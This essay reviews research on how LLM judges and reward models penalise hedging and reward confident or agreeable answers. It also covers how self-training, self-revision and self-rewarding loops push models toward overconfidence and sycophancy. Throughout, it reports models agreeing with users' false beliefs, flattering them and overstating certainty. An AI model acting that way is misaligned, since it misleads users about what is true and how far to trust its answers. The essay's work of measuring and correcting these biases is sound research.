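In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had ranked and had a model rewrite the better answer to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more so. They then measured the share of each judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong. It was 35.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo but much lower for more recent general-purpose models: 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.0% for Kimi K2, 10.3% for o4-mini and 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1. Small models trained specifically as judges did worst, with Prometheus-7B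 at 68.4%. Seven reward models ranged from 6.3% to 28.1%.

These percentages may include verdicts that judges changed for other reasons. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong after the rewriting, but also 291 from wrong to right. Its net preference for assertive answers may therefore be very small.

There is less evidence on judges from 2026. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had three models review scientific papers rewritten to sound more or less confident. Adding boosters (words that stress certainty) to the hedged versions lowered the scores all three gave. Removing boosters from the confident versions significantly changed only the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were higher with the boosters left in. As in EMBER, extra emphasis does not reliably improve a judge's verdict.

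Some older biases have faded. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that five language models released in 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. The swap did change the verdicts of all eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns probabilities instead of text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. None of the nine biases they tested concerns hedging or agreement with the user, so the study provides no direct evidence about either. The penalty for doubt is well documented in several judges from 2024, seems weaker in strong judges from 2025, and remains uncertain in the newest ones.

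### Empty hedges and informative hedges

A developer could reply that many hedges deserve a low score. If a chatbot ends every answer with "I may be mistaken", the phrase doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. A hedge is informative only if answers with it are wrong more often than answers without it.

By that standard, the hedges that models write unprompted are only weakly informative. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. Among attempted answers, 64.0% of the hedged ones were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the unhedged ones. The models' wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

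These figures also show why a judge might mark down doubt. They imply that about 200 of the 1,169 attempted answers were hedged. Discarding them would raise accuracy from about 56% to 60%, so a judge that cannot check the facts can reasonably treat a hedge as a sign of error. But the filter would also discard 72 right answers and leave 390 wrong ones, none of them hedged. A model trained on the remaining answers would see no examples of how to express doubt.

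Hedges can be much more informative than this. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examines questions on which a model's own knowledge may conflict with another source. When a Qwen model introduced its own knowledge with words such as "I am confident", it was right 79.9% of the time. That fell to 41.7% with "I believe" or "likely", and to 28.3% with "not sure" or "possibly". A Llama model showed the same order. The main weakness was that the Qwen model used no such words in 67% of its answers.

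A model judge would have some reason to mark down hedges on correct statements, because they can make people less likely to accept those statements. In an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedges placed only on an AI system's errors cut people's acceptance of those errors from 59% to 34%. When the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct statements, and people's acceptance of such statements dropped from 87% to 49%.

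The hedges in EMBER carried no information about error, because GPT-4o added them without regard to whether the answer was right. A judge might fairly deduct marks for style in that case, but not mark a right answer wrong. Zhou and colleagues put the assertive wording on the worse answers, which tests whether misplaced confidence can mislead a judge. Neither study shows how judges treat hedges that mark answers more likely to be wrong. To learn whether judges can tell such hedges from routine disclaimers, researchers would have to compare the penalties for each.

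### When confidence is a number

Reward models favour confidence even when it appears only as a number after the answer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used about 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench in which one answer is known to be better. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each answer, so that, as in EMBER, the expressed confidence was unrelated to quality.

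The table shows the results for two reward models, and for the second one again after a correction explained below.

| What the reward model preferred | ArmoRM | Llama-3 reward model | Llama-3 reward model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better answer, with no scores attached | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| The better answer with a low score over the worse answer with a high one | 41% | 48% | 69% |
| The high score, on two copies of the better answer | 97% | 97% | 64% |
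| The high score, on two copies of the worse answer | 87% | 94% | 38% |

It is reasonable to prefer high confidence on a good answer, because a right answer is more useful when stated confidently. The fault is preferring high confidence on bad answers too. ArmoRM did this so strongly that it chose the worse answer in most pairs where that answer had the higher confidence score. The bias was weaker in Tulu-2-DPO, a language model that can also serve as a reward model, which preferred the high score about 60% of the time on both good and bad answers.

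Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. The first retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair, with a high and a low confidence score attached to each answer. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the model to prefer the high score on the better answer and the low score on the worse one. As the last column of the table shows, the retrained model usually prefers low confidence on bad answers, and is about as good as before at choosing between answers without scores.

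The second correction leaves the reward model alone and changes how reinforcement learning uses it. The training program removes the confidence line from an answer, obtains a reward *r* for the rest, and compares it with a running average of recent rewards. It then adjusts the reward according to the stated confidence *c*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − average) × (*c* − 0.5)

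Suppose the average reward is 1. An answer with a reward of 2 gets 2.8 if the model stated 90% confidence, but only 1.4 if it stated 20%. An answer with a reward of 0 gets −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 20%. So the model gains by stating high confidence in its above-average answers and low confidence in the others.

Neither method needs an answer key, so both are easy to use, but they treat the reward model's score as a stand-in for the truth. A polished wrong answer that scores above average earns more if the model states high confidence in it. The adjustment is also linear in *c*, so a model that maximised it would always state either 0% or 100% confidence. The formula therefore pushes confidence in the right direction but doesn't reward an accurate percentage.

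The researchers trained models with each method and tested them on six sets of questions. These are the averages for Llama3-8B when it reasoned step by step.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 0.58 | 64% |
| Some prompts ask for confidence, uncorrected reward model | 0.35 | 0.54 | 64% |
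| First correction (retrained reward model) | 0.26 | 0.57 | 66% |
| Second correction (adjusted reward) | 0.21 | 0.58 | 66% |

The third row shows that the reward model's bias carries over to the trained model. Its accuracy is almost the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning, but both measures of confidence are worse. On an object-counting test, its AUROC is 0.50, which is chance level.

Both corrections undo that damage and lower ECE below the level of ordinary training, but AUROC is the same as with ordinary training. The paper describes AUROC as consistently higher, which these averages don't support. The corrected models' overall confidence is closer to their accuracy than with ordinary training, but it is no better at indicating which answers are likely to be wrong.

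A third version looks more promising. It skips the separate reward model and trains a Mistral model directly on the pairs with confidence scores attached. Average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66, and ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.18. Training on the same additional pairs without confidence scores gave 0.61 and 0.24, so roughly half of the improvement came from the additional pairs themselves.

These results concern confidence scores written as a number on a separate line. Leng and colleagues did not test whether a model that learns to write "Confidence: 3" also learns to say "I'm not sure" in ordinary conversation.

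### Kimi K2: a production model that grades itself

Kimi K2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with rubrics that contain such preferences. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers used outside checks for mathematics and code where they could, and self-rewarding for creative writing and open-ended questions. In self-rewarding, the model writes several answers to a prompt, then ranks them by comparing pairs against the rubrics. These rankings serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

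The rubrics come in three groups. The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural and engaging conversation, and an objective tone. Of the two printed "prescriptive" rules, one forbids opening with a compliment, such as "Good question!", and the other forbids explaining why the answer is a good one. Human staff wrote the third group for particular kinds of instruction. The critic can weigh most of the rubrics against its own judgement.

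The developers warn that the system "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive" for two reasons. First, they say the prescriptive rules prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", although the printed list of rules contains no such ban. Second, the clarity rubric rewards a single, decisive answer when the user asks for a recommendation. They expect the model to overstate its certainty occasionally as a result, and suggest that later versions of the system could treat calibrated uncertainty in finer detail.

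The ban on phrases such as "this may not be accurate" makes an implicit preference for confidence unusually easy to see. The developers wanted to remove phrases that add no information, not to reward overconfidence, and this phrase often adds none. But the ban applies whatever the reason for the phrase, so a justified warning about a drug interaction loses marks just as a reflexive disclaimer under a recipe does.

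The model's developers do have a partial safeguard. During training, they keep updating the critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers, to tie its judgements to something objective. That could make the critic better at recognising right answers, but not necessarily at recognising justified doubt, because a wrong answer fails a correctness check whether or not it expresses doubt. The warning is also a prediction about the trained model, not a measurement of it.

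The rules on flattery work in the opposite direction. Under one core rubric, unwarranted praise of the user lowers the score, and a prescriptive rule forbids compliments at the start of an answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that model judges tend to choose flattering answers much more often than people do, and an explicit rule can counter that bias. The same rubric therefore removes one dishonest habit while making another more likely. It also covers only part of sycophancy, because an answer can confirm a user's false belief without praising the user.

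Zhou and colleagues included the finished Kimi K2 among their judges, with a different prompt. When they rewrote the worse answer to agree with or flatter the user and removed agreement and flattery from the better one, 11.9% of Kimi K2's correct verdicts became wrong. The share was 8.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 14.8% for o4-mini, and between 10.5% and 20.5% for seven reward models.

### Where a preference for agreement comes from

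The standard explanation for sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). As *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts, the 2023 paper found that human raters in an Anthropic dataset were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising a model against the resulting scores sometimes made it more agreeable and less truthful. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

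Newer measurements suggest the preference is real but uneven. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often correct, so they had a model judge label how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The judge's labels matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The table compares preferred answers with the alternatives in three datasets.

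| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of the gap came from cases in which the user was right. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in the first two datasets, where raters were rewarding correct answers. A preference for agreement is more worrying when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

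The difference may arise because Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own questions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that match it. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this idea, but the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and models, so the comparison doesn't test it.

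Even a dataset in which raters are right to reward agreement could mislead a reward model. If most users' claims are valid, agreement correlates with quality, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself.

Shapira and colleagues work out when a set of comparisons will produce a reward model that favours agreement. For a prompt on which the user is wrong, only comparisons between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them matter. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters accurately, the reward model will favour agreement on average when the mean log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer is above zero.

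A few comparisons in which raters strongly reject agreement can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in each of nine comparisons, but only 2% of the time in a tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous. The log-odds of preferring agreement are about 0.41 in each of the nine and −3.89 in the tenth. Their mean is slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction even though raters usually prefer agreement in nine of the ten comparisons.

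The researchers tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest.

### From scores to agreeable models

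The effect of such scores on selection follows the covariance rule given earlier. In the case of best-of-*N* selection, which samples *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, Shapira and colleagues derive this form:

change in agreement rate = *N* × Cov(agreement, *U*^(*N*−1))

*U* is an answer's rank among everything the model might write for that prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake, and their average rank is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for all answers. With two samples, 2 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 36%, of selected answers agree with the mistake. As *N* grows, only the top of the ranking matters, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can have a large effect even if most agreeing answers score badly. If the model almost never agrees with the mistake, the filter has few such answers to select.

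The researchers confirmed the direction of the effect by sampling more candidate answers. The selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic where it scored correction higher. This experiment selected answers without training on them. The researchers also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward model's preference for agreement from the effects of everything else that changed in training.

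To isolate the effect of the judge's instructions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained 40 copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, each against a different rubric. They chose 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric instructed the judge to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A second rubric for each value rewarded its opposite. A judge scored each copy's answers under its assigned rubric, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

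After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested each model on 3,328 new messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on its opposite and 37.9% for models trained with a neutral judge. The difference had the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points. It also grew throughout training:

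| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement from emphasising the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

The effect is modest, and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The researchers also used only one small model and one training method, so the effect could be quite different in size in a commercial system. But the experiment connects all three findings about agreement: the judge's rubric favoured it, training reinforced answers that contained it, and the finished model agreed with more false or unsupported claims, even though the initial instruction called only for supportive or harmonious answers.

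## Does training on self-selected answers make a model overconfident?

A judge that penalizes hedging can teach a model to sound surer than it should. Without such a judge, training a model on its own answers does not automatically make it overconfident. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) point out in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* that training on exact samples of a model's own output does not, on average, shift the model in any direction, including toward more certainty in the answers it already favors. If self-trained models become overconfident, some other part of the procedure must be responsible.

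### Why the average push is zero

Training on an answer *y* moves the model's parameters in the direction that makes *y* more probable. That direction is the gradient of log *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the probability the model gives the answer. If the answers are exact samples from the model, each one turns up with probability *p*(*y*), so the average gradient is a weighted sum over all possible answers:

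Σ *p*(*y*) × gradient of log *p*(*y*) = Σ gradient of *p*(*y*) = gradient of Σ *p*(*y*) = gradient of 1 = 0

The first step works because the gradient of log *p* is the gradient of *p* divided by *p*. The last step works because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

Suppose a model answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and a single parameter, the log-odds of A, sets these probabilities. Training on an A raises that parameter by 0.3 units, and training on a B lowers it by 0.7. The As are more common but each has a smaller effect, so the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

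A filter upsets this balance. By the selection identity from the first section, the average push among the kept answers depends on the covariance between the gradient and the chance of being kept. The table shows the average push towards A per kept answer.

| Answers the filter keeps | If A is right | If B is right |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0 | 0 |
| Those that match the majority (A) | +0.3 | +0.3 |
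| Those that match an answer key | +0.3 | −0.7 |

Training on answers selected by majority vote makes a model more confident in its most common answer, whether or not that answer is right, while selecting answers with an answer key makes the model less confident in that answer when it is wrong.

The identity describes the average update at the model's current parameters. Real training uses a limited number of samples, so the identity rules out systematic drift but not random change.

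### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit and his co-authors ran a training loop on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. In each round, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions, and the researchers trained it on all its answers, right or wrong. After five rounds, they gave it 600 multiple-choice questions from a version of MMLU and measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. They ran the loop three times with different random seeds.

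The model was badly overconfident before training. It chose the right option 57.3% of the time, with an average confidence of 96.3%. Its confidence had little room to rise, and almost anything that made it less certain would have lowered its ECE. The researchers therefore calibrated the starting model and applied the same correction after training. They call the remaining gap between average confidence and accuracy "calibration drift". Positive drift means the model has become more confident than it was at its calibrated starting point.

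| Measure | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Calibration drift | About 0 | +0.049 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of questions | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Accuracy and AUROC barely changed, but average confidence ended almost five points above accuracy. The last row matters most to users because they are least likely to check the answers a model seems surest of. That row covers only 120 questions, so the drop amounts to about eight more mistakes. However, average precision, which gives extra weight to the most confident answers, also fell in all three runs by more than chance would explain.

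### What rescaling can repair

The correction is called temperature scaling. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T*, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

rescaled probability = *p*^(1/*T*) ÷ sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all options

A temperature *T* above 1 makes the model less confident. With two options and *T* = 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%, and 90% becomes 75%. If a model is too confident about everything, a single well-chosen temperature can make its average confidence match its accuracy.

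Suppose the model gives 99% to a wrong answer and 90% to a right one. After rescaling, the wrong answer still has the higher confidence, at 91% against 75%, and no temperature reverses the order. To lower only the wrong answer's confidence, a developer would need to know which answer is wrong, and the confidence scores don't contain that information. With more than two options, rescaling can change the order of some answers, but not based on which ones are right. Lost discrimination is therefore more serious than a general rise in confidence.

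Developers usually need questions with known answers to find the right temperature. Sumit and colleagues instead chose the temperature at which the trained model's predictions were, on average, as spread out as those of the calibrated starting model. In all but one of the variants where they tested this method, the ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from using labelled questions.

For the standard loop, though, rescaling made almost no difference. ECE was 0.090 with the original temperature and 0.089 with one refitted on labelled questions. Rescaling helped much more when confidence had moved further. In a variant that replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, the model became underconfident by 19 points, and rescaling cut its ECE from 0.192 to 0.074. So rescaling can correct large shifts in overall confidence, but it doesn't solve the problem of extra mistakes among the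 standard loop's most confident answers.

### Repeated fitting and truncated sampling

The zero-gradient identity assumes exact sampling. The loop had no filter, but it departed from exact sampling in two ways, both common in practice, so the identity does not rule out the drift in confidence.

The first is repetition. The researchers trained the model on each answer twice. One pass moves the model towards that answer, and the second moves it further.

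The second is truncation. The researchers used top-*p* sampling with a limit of 0.95, which samples only from the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability. When a single token has at least 95% probability, the sampler always picks it. This happened for 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds. As the model became more certain, its answers became less varied, which made the next round of training data even more one-sided.

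To separate the two causes, the researchers changed one at a time and tracked entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are. The table shows the percentage of its entropy that the model kept from one round to the next while writing its training answers. A value of 100% means the model is not becoming more certain.

| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round | Calibration drift | Runs |
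|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, truncated sampling | 79.5% | +0.049 | 3 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% | +0.026 | 1 |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 94.4% | −0.017 | 3 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% | −0.073 | 1 |
| Random half of the answers, two passes | 88.1% | −0.003 | 3 |
| More confident half of the answers, two passes | 83.0% | +0.046 | 1 |

Entropy stayed flat with one pass over exact samples, as the identity predicts. Repetition accounts for more of the decline than truncation does. Extra training alone does not explain the effect of repetition, because the model lost entropy faster with two passes over a random half of the answers than with one pass over all of them, which takes the same number of training steps.

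However, flat entropy did not guarantee good calibration. The model trained on one pass of exact samples ended up 7.3 points underconfident on the multiple-choice test. The identity applies to the answers the model trains on, so the model's confidence on a different kind of question can still change.

Only the last row involves a model selecting data by its own confidence. Keeping the more confident half of the answers produced a drift of +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. The model became about as overconfident as in the standard loop, despite training on half as many answers. The covariance argument predicts drift in this direction, since the filter favours answers the model was already likely to give. But the finding comes from a single run with one small model, and the researchers present it as a warning, not a result. The filter did not visibly harm discrimination, with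 an AUROC of 0.725 against 0.721 for the random half.

Changing the training objective tended to improve either drift or ranking, but not both. An entropy bonus, which rewards less certain predictions, kept drift at zero but did not significantly improve AUROC. A focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, raised AUROC to 0.742 but left the model underconfident by 13 points. Rescaling then reduced that model's ECE from 0.147 to 0.094 and kept the AUROC gain.

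### Confidence over rounds of self-revision

Some self-improvement methods have the model criticise and rewrite its answers instead of retraining it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-2-7B-chat and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Each model answered MMLU questions, wrote feedback on its own answers and revised them over several rounds.

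The paper reports that ECE rose steadily over the rounds. By the fifth round, both models were making more mistakes among their high-confidence answers. The DeepSeek version's ECE started high and stayed high. Llama 2 was better calibrated at first and got worse, but its accuracy also fell, which can raise ECE even if confidence stays the same. Longer written reasoning before an answer generally went with lower ECE, particularly for Llama 2.

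The rounds took place in the prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged. The study therefore shows what may happen to answers that a model revises before training on them, but it doesn't show what the training would do. When the researchers trained both models on a separate dataset of corrected answers, Llama 2's calibration improved but the DeepSeek version's worsened.

The researchers also tried calibrating the model before the revisions, after every round, or once at the end. The abstract recommends calibrating after every round, but the results section reports the lowest ECE from calibrating once at the end. The effect of calibrating only at the start did not last, and for Llama 2, ECE ended up higher than with no calibration. A developer who calibrates a model and then lets it revise its own work can't assume that it is still calibrated afterward.

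### The self-confirming loop

Self-rewarding can put the model's confidence directly into the training signal. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this over-rewards confident mistakes.

They consider two simple rules for rewarding answers. A majority vote gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if not. The other rule gives each answer a reward equal to the fraction of sampled answers that agree with it. The table compares these rewards with those an answer key would give when seven of ten answers give one result, the other three give another, and one of the two results is right.

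| Rule | Reward for the seven | Reward for the three | Average error if the seven are right | Average error if the seven are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of answers | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Rewarding only the majority answer gives perfect rewards when the model is confident and right, but the worst possible rewards when it is confident and wrong. Rewarding each answer by its share of the votes is less extreme in both cases.

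Tan and colleagues define three measures of how such rewards go wrong:

- reward noise, the average difference between the reward an answer gets and the reward an answer key would give it;
- self-feedback bias, which measures how closely the rewards match those the model's own answers would produce without outside input, with 1 meaning an exact match;
- symmetry bias, which measures whether the errors lean towards rewarding wrong answers or towards denying rewards to right ones.

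The third measure needs a baseline. If a model is right 75% of the time and reward errors are random, there should be three unrewarded right answers for every rewarded wrong one, because there are three times as many right answers as wrong ones. A negative symmetry bias means that rewarded wrong answers make up a larger share of the reward errors than in this baseline.

In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained a small model on arithmetic and introduced errors into otherwise correct rewards. More errors slowed learning and eventually made training collapse. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Tying the rewards more closely to the model's own predictions helped when its most common answer was right and hurt when that answer was wrong. When the model rewarded itself without correction, the errors accumulated and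 increasingly came from over-rewarding wrong answers.

To remedy this, the researchers let two models determine the reward. They train the models side by side, mostly on different questions. Each model writes eight answers per question, and the rewards are based on all 16. The reward rule is close to a majority vote when most answers agree, but it gives minority answers more credit when the answers are divided. The method also trains on fewer of the doubtful answers. This selection reduced the average reward error from 65.5% to 50.5% on questions where the most common of the 16 answers was wrong. At the end, the researchers merge the two models into one.

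They tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using six sets of competition-style mathematics problems.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.7% |
| The model judges its own answers | 13.4% |
| Share of answers | 27.1% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% |
| Two-model ensemble | 37.5% |
| Answer key | 38.9% |

The ensemble scored 2.2 points higher than the best earlier method and 1.4 points lower than an answer key, which closed more than half of the gap between them. (The paper reports these differences as relative figures, 6.2% and 3.6%.) Two models can still share a mistake, especially if they start from the same base model, and their combined vote will then reward it.

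The main results cover accuracy and reward errors, not ECE, so they don't show that the ensemble improves calibration. The paper reports that the ensemble's predictions had lower entropy than those of other self-rewarding methods and treats this as a sign of stability. But lower entropy means greater certainty, which is an improvement only if accuracy rises to match.

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, did measure confidence after self-rewarding. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether its reasoning on each question was correct and used the probability it assigned to "true" as a confidence score. They then trained the model to prefer its higher-scoring solutions. On a set of difficult science questions, average confidence in the reasoning rose from 84% to 95%, while the share of reasoning that OpenAI's o4-mini judged correct rose from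 79.2% to 81.5%, so the gap grew from about 5 points to more than 13.

The model's answers became more accurate on all four benchmarks it trained for, but the score that the training rewarded rose much faster than the quality it was supposed to measure. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident scores could lead the method to reinforce incorrect reasoning.

### When an answer key does the selecting

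Using an answer key instead of the model's own score prevents wrong final answers from being rewarded, but the model can still become overconfident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model had become more accurate.

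A reward for correctness gives the model no incentive to stay uncertain. The expected reward is the total probability the model gives to right answers, so it is highest when the model produces only right answers. The paper concludes that the best strategy is to put all the probability on a single correct solution. However, a mixture of several correct solutions would earn just as much, so the reward doesn't require this concentration. Ma and colleagues argue that the resulting certainty carries over to new problems, where the model's answer may be wrong.

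Filtering with an answer key can make a model overconfident even on familiar questions. Suppose 100 questions look alike to the model, and the right answer is A for 70 of them and B for the other 30. If the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated. If the developer samples one answer to each question and keeps only the right ones, about 49 As and 9 Bs remain. A now makes up 84% of the kept answers, although it is right for only 70% of the questions. The table shows what happens if the model learns these proportions and the developer repeats the process.

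| Round | Probability the model gives A | How often A is right | Sampled answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 1 | 84% | 70% | 64% |
| 2 | 93% | 70% | 67% |
| 3 | 97% | 70% | 69% |

Every answer in the training data is correct, and accuracy improves with each round of training, but the model ends up 97% confident in an answer that is right 70% of the time. The filter removes most of the cases in which the less likely answer was right, because the model rarely guesses it. Sampling each question until the model gets it right would avoid this. The kept answers would then include 70 As and 30 Bs, and the model would stay calibrated.

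Verified rewards and self-scoring can therefore both raise confidence, but they affect confident mistakes differently. A majority vote reinforces such a mistake every time, whereas an answer key never rewards it, and training with the key makes the mistake less common if the model sometimes finds the right answer. But if all the sampled answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward. The training method Ma and colleagues used compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so the model learns nothing from that question and the mistake remains.

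### The same answer, shown as the model's own

Self-scoring is also unreliable because models tend to rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. The researchers tested every option for each question, so the models were often rating answers they would not have chosen.

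| How the model expressed confidence | Extra confidence in "its own" answer | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| A percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences in confidence of 7.6 to 22.2 points. The effect also appeared in mathematics problems and in questions without answer options. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making models trust the user's answer more. The wording may contribute as well as the position, since at least one prompt asked about "your answer" in the first case and "the answer" in the second.

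In the open-weight models, confidence rose for right and wrong answers alike. A self-rewarding system that only ranks a model's answers against each other might be unaffected, because every candidate gets a similar boost. A filter with a fixed threshold, such as keeping answers rated at least 90% likely to be correct, would let through more mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest putting the answer in the user's message when asking the model for its confidence, which improves calibration and adds no overhead. They did not test how this would change a model trained on the resulting scores.

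### Why some studies report better calibration

Several experiments seem to contradict the idea that training on self-selected answers causes overconfidence. One uses almost the same signal as the self-rewarding methods described above. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) had a model write ten answers to each question and ranked them by confidence. They measured confidence as the gap in probability between the most likely and second most likely tokens, averaged over the final answer. They then trained a reward model on these rankings and used it for reinforcement learning, a method they call RLSF.

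| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy (school science) | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.161 | 0.051 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 54.5% | 61.1% | 0.251 | 0.196 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.7% | 58.6% | 0.429 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 0.122 | 0.125 |

The largest improvement, in the first row, probably comes from correcting underconfidence. Gemma 2 was already right 97% of the time, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.03 of its ECE of 0.161. The rest must have come from answers that were right more often than the model's confidence implied. Raising the model's confidence would therefore improve its calibration.

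The second row has another possible explanation. Phi-2's accuracy rose by 6.7 points and its ECE fell by 5.5. If the model was overconfident at the start, the gain in accuracy could have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by that much without any fall in confidence. Calibration hardly changed in the mathematics tests. Gemma 2's ECE rose slightly on both of its mathematics tests, although the paper claims that RLSF improves calibration on every task tested.

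The effect on calibration depends on how a developer uses the confidence scores as well as on where they come from. Van Niekerk and colleagues used the same confidence rankings to train models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. With this method, ECE got worse in five of six comparisons, rising to 0.309 for Phi-2.

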